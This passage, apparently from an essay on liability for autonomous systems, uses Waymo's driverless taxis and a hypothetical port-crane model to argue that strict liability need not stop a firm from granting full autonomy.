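Waymo's expansion shows that a company can accept most of the responsibility and still grant a great deal of autonomy. Its taxis have no driver to blame, so it must expect claims when they injure someone. Strict liability would not necessarily stop such a company from granting autonomy. In the crane model, if better software cut the accident rate under full autonomy from 10% to 5%, the port would earn £2.5 million a year after paying for all the harm, and would choose full autonomy even under strict liability.
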